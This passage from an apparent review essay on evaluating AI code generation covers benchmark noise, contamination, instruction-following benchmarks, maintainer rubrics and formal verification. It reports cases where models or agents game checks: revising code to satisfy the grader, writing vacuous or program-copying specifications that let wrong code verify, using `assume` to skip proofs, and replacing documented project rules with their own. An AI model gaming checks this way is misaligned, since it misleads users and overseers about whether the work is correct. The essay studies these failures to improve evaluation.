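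Prompt A is probably an improvement. Prompt B changed the results on 70 problems, some for the better and some for the worse, much as the shortened prompts did in the study by Akli and colleagues. Prompt B's net gain could easily be due to chance.

Hamdi and colleagues counted changes in this way for all 102 combinations of six models and their 17 tasks. When the models could run code in the simple agent program, they had more successes on 41 combinations, including ten they had never solved before, and fewer on 12. With OpenHands, a general-purpose agent program, they improved on 31 and got worse on 18. Some of these changes are noise. If a model's true success rate on a task stays at 80%, its number of successes in five attempts will still fall about a third of the time.

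Comparing many models at once requires a further correction, because some gaps will look significant by chance. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) reanalysed a ranking of nine models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and found that three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models were not significant after the correction. *SafeLLM4SE* (2026), a guide to such comparisons, recommends reporting the difference with its confidence interval, the statistical test with its p-value, and the effect size.

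Someone comparing two prompts for a single function can average only over attempts. If one prompt succeeds 3 times out of 8 and another 6 times out of 8, the second looks twice as good. But if the prompts were equally good and produced nine successes between them, a gap at least this large would occur about 31% of the time. A few dozen attempts with each prompt would give a much clearer answer.

### Contamination

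Confidence intervals don't protect against contamination. If a model has seen the problems in training, more attempts only measure its memory more precisely.

The strongest evidence is a model reciting a problem that nobody showed it. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports a test of four base models, which have not yet had training on instructions. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a benchmark problem, then let it continue past its answer. A problem counted as leaked only if the model wrote out another problem from the same benchmark in full, together with the exact text of its reference solution. On HumanEval, the results were:

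| Base model | HumanEval problems recited with their solutions |
|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% |

ERNIE even reproduced a typing error, "examble", from one of the originals. When the researchers recalculated the scores with every leaked problem marked wrong, ERNIE's HumanEval score fell from 100% to 3.66%, which represents the six problems it didn't recite. The lower score doesn't measure its ability, because the model could probably have solved many of the recited problems anyway.

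A low recitation rate doesn't prove that a benchmark is clean, either. ERNIE recited only 6.1% of HumanEval+, although HumanEval+ is based on the same problems as HumanEval. This is probably because the matching rule also required a match with the reference solutions, which are new in HumanEval+.

For most models, outsiders have to look for indirect signs that the model saw the test problems in training. If a benchmark records when each problem appeared, they can compare a model's scores on problems from before and after its training data ends. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) describes how LiveCodeBench's release dates allow this. But a lower score on newer problems may only mean that they are harder. Outsiders can also rewrite a problem with new names and a new story while keeping the task the same. A lower score on the rewritten version suggests that the model had recognized the original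 wording, unless the rewriting made the problem harder to understand.

Xue, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Retrieval*, combined the two methods. They rewrote 342 LiveCodeBench problems from two periods and gave two models both versions, with one attempt in each of five programming languages:

| Model | Contest dates | Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | September 2024 to January 2025 | 42.6% | 34.0% |
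| Gemini 3 Flash | January to April 2025 | 37.6% | 31.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2024 to January 2025 | 34.7% | 22.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | January to April 2025 | 28.5% | 30.3% |

Claude's results are the most convincing because its score fell by 12.3 points on the older problems and hardly changed on the newer ones, so the rewriting alone doesn't seem to make problems harder for it. Gemini's score fell in both periods, which could mean that it had seen the newer problems too or that it handles the rewritten versions less well. The stated cutoff dates don't show which explanation is right. Both models have a knowledge cutoff of January 2025, but Claude's training data extends to July 2025, after the last of the problems.

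Problems with known release dates protect against contamination only until developers train models on them. Akli and colleagues call LiveCodeBench "contamination-free by design", but the release that many studies use ends in April 2025, before most current models were trained. *Planning-Coding Separation in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) also uses Code2Bench, which has 217 function-level tasks from code that programmers committed between May and September 2025. These tasks will also stop protecting against contamination as newer models are trained on them.

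Agents show similar signs on larger tasks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tested Kimi K3.1 Pro on 89 familiar software tasks and on versions with changed requirements or starting code. Its success rate fell from 83.8% on the originals to 68.0% on the changed versions. The changes may have made some tasks harder, but there is also more direct evidence. When asked to list its instructions for a task about writing four-part harmony, the model included the exact vocal ranges that the hidden tests checked, even though the task had never mentioned those ranges.

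A user can try the same thing on a single function by changing one rule. If a prompt asks for `longest` to return the last of several tied strings and the model's code still returns the first, the model may have written the familiar version instead of following the specification.

### Which function-level benchmarks still separate models

HumanEval and MBPP are now so easy that the developers of the leading models have stopped reporting scores on them, according to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026).

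Even the leading models fail many tasks on BigCodeBench, whose functions have to call a variety of software libraries, but published scores differ. Michels and colleagues put the leading models at around 60%, while *The Capability Frontier* (2026) gives 35.8% for the best single model it tested. A gap that large suggests different versions of the benchmark or different test conditions, so scores from separate sources are not comparable.

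LiveCodeBench, which asks mostly for whole programs, is close to its ceiling. *BenchEvolver* (2026) reports that leading models average over 90% on it and over 99% on its easy problems. The researchers built a harder set of 91 problems, LiveCodeBench-Plus. They mainly changed the solutions of existing problems so that the old method no longer worked, then wrote new descriptions and tests to match. GPT-5.5 solved 62.6%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 59.1%, GPT-5.4 54.1% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 27.5%. The researchers kept only problems the tested models solved between 5% and 75% of the time, so the set ranks strong models well but doesn't show how often they fail on ordinary functions.

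The finite element tasks of Hamdi and colleagues are closer to the standard task of writing a function from its docstring. Their 15 models differed widely when they had to answer without running code. These are six of the results:

| Model | Attempts that passed |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 82.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 80.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 54.1% |
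| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 32.9% |

The benchmark clearly separates the top of this table from the bottom, but not the leading models from one another. Fable succeeded in just four more attempts than Astra, out of 85 each on only 17 tasks. Some tasks also contribute little to the ranking. On one, 14 of the 15 models succeeded every time. On another, which asks for the shape functions of a triangular plate element, only four of the models' 75 attempts succeeded.

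## Measuring instructions that output tests miss

Pass@k and pass^k both depend on tests of what a function returns. A specification may also say how to write the code, and a function can break such a rule while returning the right answer every time. *CIFE* (Gunnu, Guttula and Patel, 2025) gives examples such as solving a task without built-in sorting functions, counting characters with Python's `collections` module, updating a grid without extra memory and hiding a password as the user types it.

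### Two versions of `longest` with the same output

Suppose the docstring of `longest` has three more requirements:

4. Do not use a built-in sorting function.
5. Leave the caller's list unchanged.
6. Do not edit any other function in the file.

A model might write this:

```python
def longest(strings):
    if not strings:
        return None
    strings.sort(key=len, reverse=True)
    return strings[0]
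```

When Python sorts in reverse, it keeps tied items in their original order, so the first of the longest strings ends up at the front. The function returns the right string for every list and passes all four earlier tests for `longest`, but it breaks requirements 4 and 5.

A better test would catch the change to the list by comparing the list with a copy made beforehand. No test of this sort can enforce requirement 4, because `sorted(strings, key=len, reverse=True)[0]` returns the same result as `max(strings, key=len)` for every non-empty list and does not modify the list. A person or a program has to inspect the code itself. Checking requirement 6 means comparing the whole file before and after the change.

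### Scripts that read the code

Python's `ast` module turns source code into a tree of its parts. This script searches the tree for the two usual ways of sorting:

```python
import ast

def uses_builtin_sort(code):
    for part in ast.walk(ast.parse(code)):
        if isinstance(part, ast.Name) and part.id == 'sorted':
            return True
        if isinstance(part, ast.Attribute) and part.attr == 'sort':
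            return True
    return False
```

Unlike a plain text search, the script ignores comments that mention `sorted`. But it still wrongly flags a harmless variable named `sorted`, and it misses `getattr(strings, 'sort')()`, an indirect call to the `sort` method. Its definition of "built-in" is also arbitrary, since it flags the NumPy library's `sort` function but not its `argsort`.

Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested 31 models in *SWE-IF* (first released as *Vibe Checker*), using only automatic checks like this one. They started with more than 800 rules in Ruff, a linter (a program that checks code against style rules), and ended up with 30 instructions. One limits line length, another limits the number of branches in a function, and a third specifies the docstring format. A language model then chose five suitable instructions for each of 1,140 BigCodeBench problems and 1,055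 LiveCodeBench problems.

With all five instructions in one prompt, Claude Opus 4 had the best result on BigCodeBench, meeting every instruction on 46.8% of problems, and GPT-5 had the best on LiveCodeBench, at 41.0%. The researchers deliberately chose hard instructions by removing any that Gemini 2.5 Flash followed more than 90% of the time without writing worse code.

Adding five instructions to a BigCodeBench prompt also made the code less likely to work, lowering pass@1 by an average of 5.8% of its original value, or about three points for a model that starts at 50%. The effect varied between models, and Claude Opus 4 did slightly better with the extra instructions. Harada and colleagues had found little change when they added style rules to simpler Python problems.

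Giving the instructions one at a time, each as a request to revise the code, raised the share of LiveCodeBench problems on which GPT-5 met all five from 41.0% to 50.1%. But it also increased the average loss in pass@1 on BigCodeBench to 9.3%, presumably because each revision is another chance to break working code. It is therefore worth rerunning the output tests after adding style rules to working code.

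### Model judges with a checklist

Scripts can't easily check whether a password is stored safely or an algorithm is fast enough. For constraints like these, researchers often give a language model the code and a checklist, and ask whether the code satisfies each item.

CIFE uses this method throughout. It contains 1,000 Python tasks from four existing collections, with an average of seven constraints each. GPT-4o mini extracted the constraints already in each task, added new ones and removed any that were vague or irrelevant, and people helped with the final review. GPT-4o mini also judged the answers of 14 models, most of them now old. These are some of the results:

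| Model | Average share of constraints met | Tasks with every constraint met | Tasks with every constraint met and correct code |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 96.7% | 84.0% | 72.0% |
| GPT-4o | 92.4% | 65.6% | 47.9% |
| Phi-4 | 91.5% | 63.7% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 79.4% | 35.8% | 17.2% |
| Granite 3.1 2B | 69.1% | 17.7% | 5.5% |

GPT-4o's drop from 92.4% to 65.6% comes mostly from small failure rates compounding over seven constraints. Reasoning seems to help. Granite 3.3 8B met every constraint on 39.3% of tasks without reasoning and 44.9% with it.

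Models most often violated constraints on security and on speed or memory. In one example, a model had to write a web service that registers users and stores passwords only in hashed form, which hides the original text. Its code saved the passwords as typed. A test that registers a user and reads the reply would not reveal this.

Two professional developers checked a sample of the judge's verdicts on constraints. Gunnu and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.83 between the judge and the developers, and 0.84 between the two developers. This agreement is good evidence for the first two columns of results. The evidence for the last column is weaker, because the same judge decided whether the code was correct by reading it, without running any tests.

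*A Hierarchical and Evolvable Benchmark for Fine-Grained Code Instruction Following* (2025) introduces MultiCodeIF, a benchmark of 2,021 tasks in 14 programming languages. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the tasks from samples of open-source code. Scripts check 16 of the benchmark's 27 kinds of constraint, such as the type of value a function returns. GPT-4 Turbo judges the other 11, including readability and the choice of algorithm.

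On tasks with a single constraint, the best of six models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded 63.0% of the time. Constraints on the language, version or library had the highest average success rate across the models (73.6%), and constraints on code quality had the lowest (33.0%). But two small models lowered the code quality average by scoring 5% and 2%. Claude scored 67% on code quality and did worst on data structures, at 50.3%.

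GPT-4o's success rate on data-structure constraints fell from 54.5% with one constraint to 18.8% with four. The paper's summary reports these figures, which cover only that model and that type of constraint.

When Claude 3.7 Sonnet was told which constraint it had broken and could try again, its success rate rose from 63.0% to 71.2% after one round of feedback and 83.4% after four. The same checks were used for both the feedback and the grading, so some of the gain may come from satisfying the checker, as can happen when agents revise code against visible tests.

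### Rules that accumulate over several turns

Coding agents often have to follow instructions about how they work as well as about the finished code. *MTAC-IFBench* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 software projects in which a user makes requests over several turns. Some constraints appear in those requests and others in a notes file that the agent reads. One constraint is to back up every file before changing it, and another is to include exactly four comment lines in each code file. Language models wrote most of the material, and 17 college students inspected it and discarded defective instructions.

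A constraint normally applies until the project ends. Projects average seven turns, with 13 active constraints per turn, so each involves about 91 checks. Scripts handle the objective ones. Judge agents, which are coding agents that inspect the project and the record of the work, handle the rest. They also check whether the finished software does what the user asked, and can operate it in a web browser to do so.

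The researchers compared 600 of these verdicts with human verdicts. Scripts agreed with the human verdicts on 92.1% of the constraints they checked, and judge agents on 92.4% of theirs. The scripts checked the more objective constraints, but a language model wrote the scripts, and a faulty script repeats its error every time it runs. On functional requirements, judge agents agreed with the human verdicts 85.5% of the time, about as often as the first two people agreed with each other (85%).

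Eleven models worked through the projects in Claude Code. These are four of them:

| Model | Constraints met | Turns with every constraint met | The same, turns 1–2 | The same, turns 9–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 80.4% | 12.7% | 27.6% | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.6% | 8.7% | 19.0% | 2.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.0% | 11.1% | 28.1% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 60.6% | 1.1% | 4.0% | 0% |

Several of the researchers work for Zhipu, which makes GLM-5.2. The agent program also affects results. In OpenCode, a rival to Claude Code, GLM-5.2 met 76.8% of constraints but met every constraint in only 6.7% of turns.

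The share of turns that meet every constraint falls partly because constraints accumulate, giving later turns more ways to fail. Accumulation alone doesn't explain why the share of individual constraints met also fell, from 81.6% to 58.2% for Gemini. Whole-turn figures are also sensitive to checking errors. A checker that wrongly flagged 5% of satisfied constraints would fail about half of all fully compliant turns with 13 constraints. Missed violations have the opposite effect, letting noncompliant turns pass, but the share of individual constraints met is still the steadier measure.

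The agents almost always followed fixed rules about where to put files and how to encode them. They did much worse with exact quantities, consistent naming across a project and the order of steps in their own work. The absolute rates are weak evidence of how agents handle everyday requests, because the prompt for generating constraints specified ones that an agent would otherwise probably violate.

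Agents had more trouble with changed rules than with added ones, perhaps because the old version remained in the conversation. Over time, they followed rules in the notes file best. When Wen and colleagues moved those rules to the system prompt or the first request in 30 of the projects, agents usually followed them less well. A rule for the whole project therefore belongs in the notes file, if someone keeps the file up to date.

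### What people accept

None of these measures shows how much people care about whether a model follows instructions. Zhong and colleagues studied this using votes from LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two models. They combined each model's pass@1 and its rate of following a single added instruction into a weighted score, then varied the weights to find the score that correlated best with ratings from the site's coding votes. On BigCodeBench, the best weight for instruction following was 40% by one measure of correlation and 70% by another.

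A score that combines working code and instruction following, with weights chosen to best match the votes, can't match them worse than either part alone. A small advantage would therefore mean nothing, but the researchers report a clear one. However, the voters compared answers to their own requests without checking them against Ruff's rules, and models that follow style rules well may also be better in other ways that voters notice. On LiveCodeBench, working code alone predicted the votes better than instruction following alone.

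More direct evidence comes from maintainers, who decide whether to merge changes into a project's main code. According to The Decoder, four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 changes written by AI agents. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests, even after adjusting for noise in their decisions. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025. Unlike human contributors, they couldn't revise their work after a review, so METR doesn't treat the result as a fundamental limit on their abilities.

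Maintainers can't review every attempt by every model. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a substitute for that review, built by the company Cognition. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote the tasks and, for each task, a rubric of weighted criteria for a good change. Ordinary tests check behaviour, scripts check which files the agent changed, and a language model judges style and design. The agent's own tests must also fail on the original code, since a test that passes before the fix doesn't show that the fix works.

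Some criteria are blocking, meaning a maintainer would refuse a change that failed them. An attempt that fails any blocking criterion scores zero. Any other attempt scores the weighted share of all the criteria it meets. To find faults in a rubric, its author tries to pass it with a deliberately incomplete solution, then writes a different kind of valid solution to see whether it fails.

The current version has more tasks that need large changes and 43% more blocking criteria. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) gives these scores, with each model at its best reasoning setting:

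| Model | FrontierCode 2.0 | Earlier version (1.1) | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 points |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 points |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 points |

Claude's score of 45.5% means that at least 45.5% of its attempts met every blocking criterion, because no attempt can score above 100%. The true share is probably higher, since most passing attempts will lose some points on style. The score does not mean that maintainers would merge 45.5% of the changes.

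Cognition sells a coding agent, Devin, and has a commercial interest in how people judge such agents. When it launched FrontierCode, it said it did not plan to publish the tasks, to avoid contamination. Withholding them also prevents outsiders from checking whether the criteria are fair. Epoch AI labels the benchmark "Not enough info" on its *FrontierCode 1.1* page.

### Requirements that nobody wrote down

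One FrontierCode task asks for a C++ function called `LOG_WARNING` and tells the agent to use it for every warning in the project. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and sent the other lines straight to the error stream. The program's output was the same as that of the maintainer's version, but the attempt failed a blocking criterion. If someone later changed where `LOG_WARNING` sends its text, the first line of these warnings would end up in a different place from the rest.

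It is debatable whether a model should lose points for missing unstated requirements. In its audits of SWE-bench, OpenAI found that tests can demand details no one mentioned. A maintainer's rubric can have the same flaw. Cognition replies that models already follow long, careful specifications well, and that users increasingly want an agent to work out what an informal request implies. If a user reports a bug in one place and the same bug exists in a neighbouring function, a good programmer fixes both.

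The two positions overlap more than they seem to, since Lu and colleagues also count a test as unfair if it checks behaviour found in neither the instruction nor the codebase. The remaining dispute is over how much an agent should infer from a codebase. In the `LOG_WARNING` task, the words "every instance" favour the maintainer, though a competent programmer could think one call per message was enough.

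Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, distinguish the requirements the user states from the true requirements, which are everything the task needs to succeed. They argue that an agent should infer the true requirements, using both the instruction and the project as evidence.

In the paper's main example, payments in an online shop keep timing out, and the user asks for code that retries each one. The shop's records show that most of the timed-out payments actually went through and only the reply was lost. An agent that follows the request literally will charge customers twice. Few people would think it unfair to expect the agent to charge each order only once, even though the user never wrote that.

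The researchers built 64 tasks with five true requirements each, all of which an agent could discover from the project. They ran the agents in three ways. One prompt told the agent to treat a partial instruction as complete, and another told it to treat the same instruction as evidence and investigate. In the third condition, the agent received all the requirements. The table shows how often the first submission met all five:

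| Model | Partial instruction, taken literally | Partial instruction, taken as evidence | All requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 10.9% | 64.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 3.1% | 21.9% | 75.0% |
| MiMo-v2.6-Pro | 10.9% | 28.1% | 81.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 18.8% | 25.0% | 81.3% |

The gap between the last two columns was 53 to 67 points for the eight strongest models. It is so large partly because the partial instruction covered at most two of the five requirements, and none in 39% of the tasks. The gap between the first two columns shows that telling an agent to investigate helps, but not nearly enough.

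The experiment did not measure how often an agent following that advice to investigate would respond to an ordinary request by adding something the user didn't want, because every task had hidden requirements to find. There is some evidence of this risk in the failures that Liu and colleagues examined. In 25 of 100, the agent had replaced a rule documented in the project with one of its own. FrontierCode has criteria that penalize unnecessary changes.

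Better models also won't be able to infer every requirement that users leave out. In 100 real conversations with coding agents, 56% of the first requests left out something that turned out to be necessary. The project contained enough information to infer 52% of the useful requirements that users added later, but the agent would have had to ask about the rest.

A written rule can leave its purpose unstated. A hand-written sort in `longest` obeys requirement 4, but it defeats the purpose if the user banned built-in sorting to make the function faster. If the function is a programming exercise, a hand-written sort may be exactly what the user wanted. Adding the reason to the docstring would make the purpose clear: "Do not use a built-in sorting function, because the lists are long and one pass is enough."

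When a specification doesn't give the reason for a rule, it is fairest to score the rules in the specification separately from those that the project clearly implies. A hand-written sort would pass on the specification's rules. It would fail on the implied rules only if something in the project, such as a time limit for the functions that call `longest`, showed that sorting was too slow.

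## Checking code against a formal specification

A machine-checked proof about `longest` covers every list that the specification allows, whereas tests cover only the particular lists they are run on. The proof requires a formal specification, which is a statement of required behaviour in logic or code that a machine can check. The precondition is what must be true of the inputs, and the postcondition is what must then be true of the result. A verifier is a program that checks whether code meets the postcondition for every input that meets the precondition.

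Verifiers check code against a specification without running it. Dafny, a programming language with its own verifier, and Verus, a verifier for Rust, turn the code and the specification into logical formulas, and an automatic solver checks that no allowed input can make the code violate the specification. Proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq check a proof that a person or a model has written out in detail.

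### `longest` in logic

Call the list *s*, its length *n* and the result *r*. The only precondition is that *s* is a list of strings. If *n* is 0, *r* must be `None`. Otherwise, the conditions from the earlier check on random lists become three clauses, which must all be true for some position *i* (∀ means "for every" and ⇒ means "implies"):

| In words | In logic |
|---|---|
| The result is in the list, at position *i* | 0 ≤ *i* < *n* and *r* = *s*[*i*] |
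| No string is longer | ∀*j*: 0 ≤ *j* < *n* ⇒ len(*s*[*j*]) ≤ len(*r*) |
| Every earlier string is shorter | ∀*j*: 0 ≤ *j* < *i* ⇒ len(*s*[*j*]) < len(*r*) |

This function meets the specification:

```python
def longest(strings):
    if not strings:
        return None
    best = strings[0]
    for k in range(1, len(strings)):
        if len(strings[k]) > len(best):
            best = strings[k]
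    return best
```

To prove this, we need a loop invariant, a fact that is true at the start of every pass through the loop. Here, the invariant is that `best` is the first of the longest strings among the first `k`.

1. At the start, `k` is 1, and the only string so far is `best`.
2. If the next string is longer than `best`, it is longer than everything before it, so it becomes the first longest. If it isn't longer, `best` keeps its place.
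3. At the end, the loop has covered the whole list, so `best` meets all three clauses.

That short argument covers infinitely many lists. Reservoir's *Verified hand-written Lean solutions to HumanEval* is a public collection of complete proofs for other functions of this size.

If someone changes `>` to `>=`, the second step fails whenever the next string ties with `best`, so the verifier rejects the function.

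Without its last clause, the postcondition needs only a weaker invariant, that `best` is among the first `k` strings and none of them is longer. The version with `>=` maintains that invariant, so a verifier can prove it correct even though it returns the last tied string. The proof is valid because the specification no longer contains the tie rule.

A bad precondition can cause the same problem. If the precondition required a non-empty list, the three attempts by Codex that crash on an empty list would all meet the specification, because the verifier would never check that input.

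### From tests to full specifications

Lahiri uses the term intent formalization for turning an informal request into specifications that a machine can check. He describes a range of them, and the first three levels all apply to `longest`:

| Level | Example | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Test | `['b', 'a']` gives `'b'` | Run the function on that input |
| Code contract | `assert result in strings` before the function returns | Evaluate the condition on every call |
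| Logical contract | The three clauses above | Prove them for every allowed input |
| Domain-specific language | The layout of a network message | Generate the code from the specification |

A code contract needs no proof, but it catches violations only as they happen while the program runs, and it slows the program. Even so, postconditions written by language models caught one in eight of the real bugs in Defects4J, a collection from large Java projects. By contrast, a system called 3DGen turned the prose standards for 20 network formats into formal specifications, and another tool used these to generate provably correct programs for reading those formats.

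Lahiri interprets the request to remove duplicates as dropping every number that appears more than once, and gives a postcondition for a user who wants this. Each number in the result must occur exactly once in the original list, and the result must include all such numbers. For `[1, 2, 3, 2, 4]`, this postcondition accepts `[1, 3, 4]` and rejects `[1, 2, 3, 4]`. But it also accepts `[4, 3, 1]` and `[1, 1, 3, 4]`, since neither condition limits the order of the results or how often each appears. The changed order may be harmless, but the repeated 1 is odd in the output of a function that removes duplicates.

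### Soundness and completeness

A specification is sound if every correct function satisfies it, and complete if every function that satisfies it is correct. A postcondition for `longest` that required the result to be longer than every other string would be unsound, because it would reject the right answer whenever strings tied for longest. Dropping the tie clause would make the specification incomplete.

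Only the user knows exactly which functions are correct, so researchers estimate a specification's soundness and completeness from examples. A sound specification should accept every known correct input-output pair. To estimate completeness, researchers replace the correct outputs with wrong ones and count how many the specification rejects. They can do this before anyone has written the function.

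| Postcondition for `longest` | `['b', 'a']` gives `'b'` | `['b', 'a']` gives `'a'` |
|---|---|---|
| All three clauses | Accepts | Rejects |
| No tie clause | Accepts | Accepts (incomplete) |
| Longer than every other string | Rejects (unsound) | Rejects |

Such checks can find errors that experts miss. Lahiri describes a specification for a function that finds the common elements of two lists. Expert reviewers had labelled the specification "strong", but it only required every element of the result to be in both lists, with no repeats, so an empty result always satisfied it. The corrected specification also requires the result to contain every common element.

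The wrong outputs have to resemble real mistakes. If none of them swapped one tied string for another, the second row of the table would look complete.

### Writing the proofs

*VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 1,006 programming competition problems in Rust, each with a Verus specification, a solution accepted by the competition site and a proof. After human reviewers had checked the specifications, the researchers converted 85% of the postconditions into runnable programs and tested them on wrong outputs. They found and repaired 60 incomplete postconditions. For example, a function that finds the first and last positions of a number in a list should return −1 twice if the number is missing, but its postcondition also accepted −9 and −8.

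They then gave ten models one attempt at each task. These are the results for three of them:

| Model | Code from description | Specification from description | Proof from specification and code | All three from description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.51% | 57.16% | 13.82% | 6.76% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95.43% | 27.24% | 12.52% | 3.58% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.14% | 22.56% | 12.92% | 3.68% |

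Adding the formal specification to the description made the code worse. GPT-5.5's score fell from 97.51% to 84.49%. A common mistake was to copy number types that exist only in Verus specifications into the Rust code.

The low proof scores are partly due to allowing only one attempt. People also rarely write a proof that the verifier accepts on the first try. On a sample of 200 problems, GPT-5.5 proved 20.5% when it had ten independent attempts, but 48.5% when it could revise a failed proof up to ten times using the verifier's error messages.

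Five months later, proof-writing was no longer the obstacle on these problems. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) translated all 1,007 problems from a slightly different release into 1,325 Lean theorems. Agents running Claude Opus 5.5 proved every theorem, at a median of 3.4 minutes and $1.20 each. The agents had tools, worked examples and up to 40 official checks per theorem, so the result isn't comparable with the one-attempt scores. But the researchers also gave Opus 5.5 ten attempts at the benchmark's own Verus task on the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs. It solved 49, 18 of them on the first attempt. It may have seen some of the reference Verus proofs, which had been public since May, whereas no Lean proofs of the theorems existed before.

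Smaller models can do this too. Claude Haiku 5.5 proved all ten theorems in a sample at medium reasoning effort or above, while its predecessor, Haiku 4.5, proved none. For comparison, *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, 2025) reported that the models of the time could write verified code from a given specification for 82% of problems in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean.

Larger programs are still difficult. *Vero* (Ye, Lou et al., 2026) gave agents 43 Lean projects with several modules each, and asked them to write the code and prove that it met all the specifications. The best agent finished 27. Agents could also submit a proof that a specification was impossible to satisfy or that the reference code was wrong, and these proofs revealed several errors that human reviewers had missed.

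In all these proof experiments, someone else had supplied the specification. Serbanuta and colleagues, whose company verifies software for customers, say they don't yet know how far their result applies to work where the specifications have to be written from scratch.

### When the model writes its own specification

In *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation*, Qian, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested that situation with VeriCodeBench, a set of 400 problems split evenly between C, Java, Rust and Python. The model reads a short request, writes a formal specification and then writes code that must verify against it. The researchers had written each problem's requirements in logic, and a solver checked whether the model's specification implied each requirement. For preconditions, the solver checked the reverse implication, so a model gained nothing by excluding difficult inputs.

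Four models, including Claude Sonnet 5, wrote code that passed verification 71% of the time. Only about 44% of programs both passed and had a specification that covered every requirement, so more than a third of the verified programs were checked against a specification that left out part of the request. For example, one Python function was supposed to return `x` if a flag was set and `y` otherwise, but its specification covered only the first case, so a function that always returned `x` would have passed.

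The researchers also built a system called CodeNova to narrow this gap. It first has the model list the individual constraints in the request, translate them into a specification and compare the result with the request. It then keeps the specification fixed while the model uses the verifier's messages to repair the code and proof hints.

| Method | Code verifies | Code verifies and specification covers everything |
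|---|---|---|
| Direct | 71.0% | about 44% |
| CodeNova's specification, without repairs | 65.6% | 45.6% |
| CodeNova | 75.7% | 49.1% |

The middle row shows that fewer programs verify against a fuller specification, because there is more to prove. Anyone who looked only at the first column would therefore prefer the worse specifications. With Claude Sonnet 5, CodeNova reached 65.5% in the last column. When the researchers supplied the specification instead, the same model and repair method produced code that verified on all 300 problems in Java, Rust and Python and on 91 of the 100 in C.

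A proof can fail even when the code is correct, because the solver may run out of time or the specification may have a gap. In one C problem, a function adds the number stored at location `b` to the number at location `a`. CodeNova's specification also required the number at `b` to stay the same, and the proof then failed because the specification allowed `a` and `b` to be the same location. In that case, changing the number at `a` also changes the number at `b`.

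### "Verified" programs with almost nothing to prove

A verifier can accept code without checking that it returns the right result. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce an earlier system that writes programs in Dafny and converts them to Python. Dafny's verifier accepted 99.1% of the system's HumanEval solutions, but 94.7% of those had no postcondition, so the verifier had checked only basic properties, such as whether the program stops. The prompt's worked example also lacked a postcondition, which explains much of the omission. Although the proofs gave little evidence that the code was correct, 92.6% of all the solutions passed HumanEval's original tests.

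Requiring a postcondition helps only if the postcondition is strong enough to rule out wrong results. In another of the paper's examples, a function should return the largest number in a list, but its postcondition requires only that the result is at least 0, so a function that always returns 0 passes. Vempaty and colleagues also tested their own system, which makes every postcondition refer to a separate specification. Of its fully verified Rust programs, 11.48% failed hidden tests on one benchmark and 14.82% on VeriContest problems. Some of those failures could come from the translation to Rust or from faulty tests. A clearer sign of flawed specifications is that only 40.7% of the VeriContest programs that passed both the proof and the tests had specifications that passed the benchmark's own checks.

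What the model sees when it writes the specification also matters. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, gave three models descriptions, each paired with an incorrect C program, without saying that the program was wrong. For each model, the researchers could confirm that the specification was faithful to the description for only about a quarter of the 903 programs. The true share may be higher, because their check couldn't classify many of GPT-5.5's more complex specifications. In 33 cases, GPT-5.5's specification let the wrong program pass, 27 times because it copied the program's error and six times because it was too weak.

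On correct programs, hiding the description made verification easier. One task is to count the cells in a diamond that grows by a ring at each step, and the program uses the formula 2*n*(*n* − 1) + 1. When GPT-5.5 was given only the program, it used the same formula as the postcondition, and the verifier accepted it immediately. When it was also given the description, it defined the count step by step, as the description did, and the solver couldn't prove that the two agree. The second specification is more useful, because a postcondition that repeats the program's formula would pass whatever that formula was.

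Given these results, the model should write the preconditions and postconditions from the description alone, before any code exists, and someone should test them on right and wrong outputs. After that, the model may change the code and the loop invariants but not the specification. Many verifiers have a command, such as `assume` in Verus, that accepts a statement without proof, so the user also needs to check that the proof doesn't use one. Xie and colleagues ran Verus with an option that forbids these commands.

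### When the effort pays

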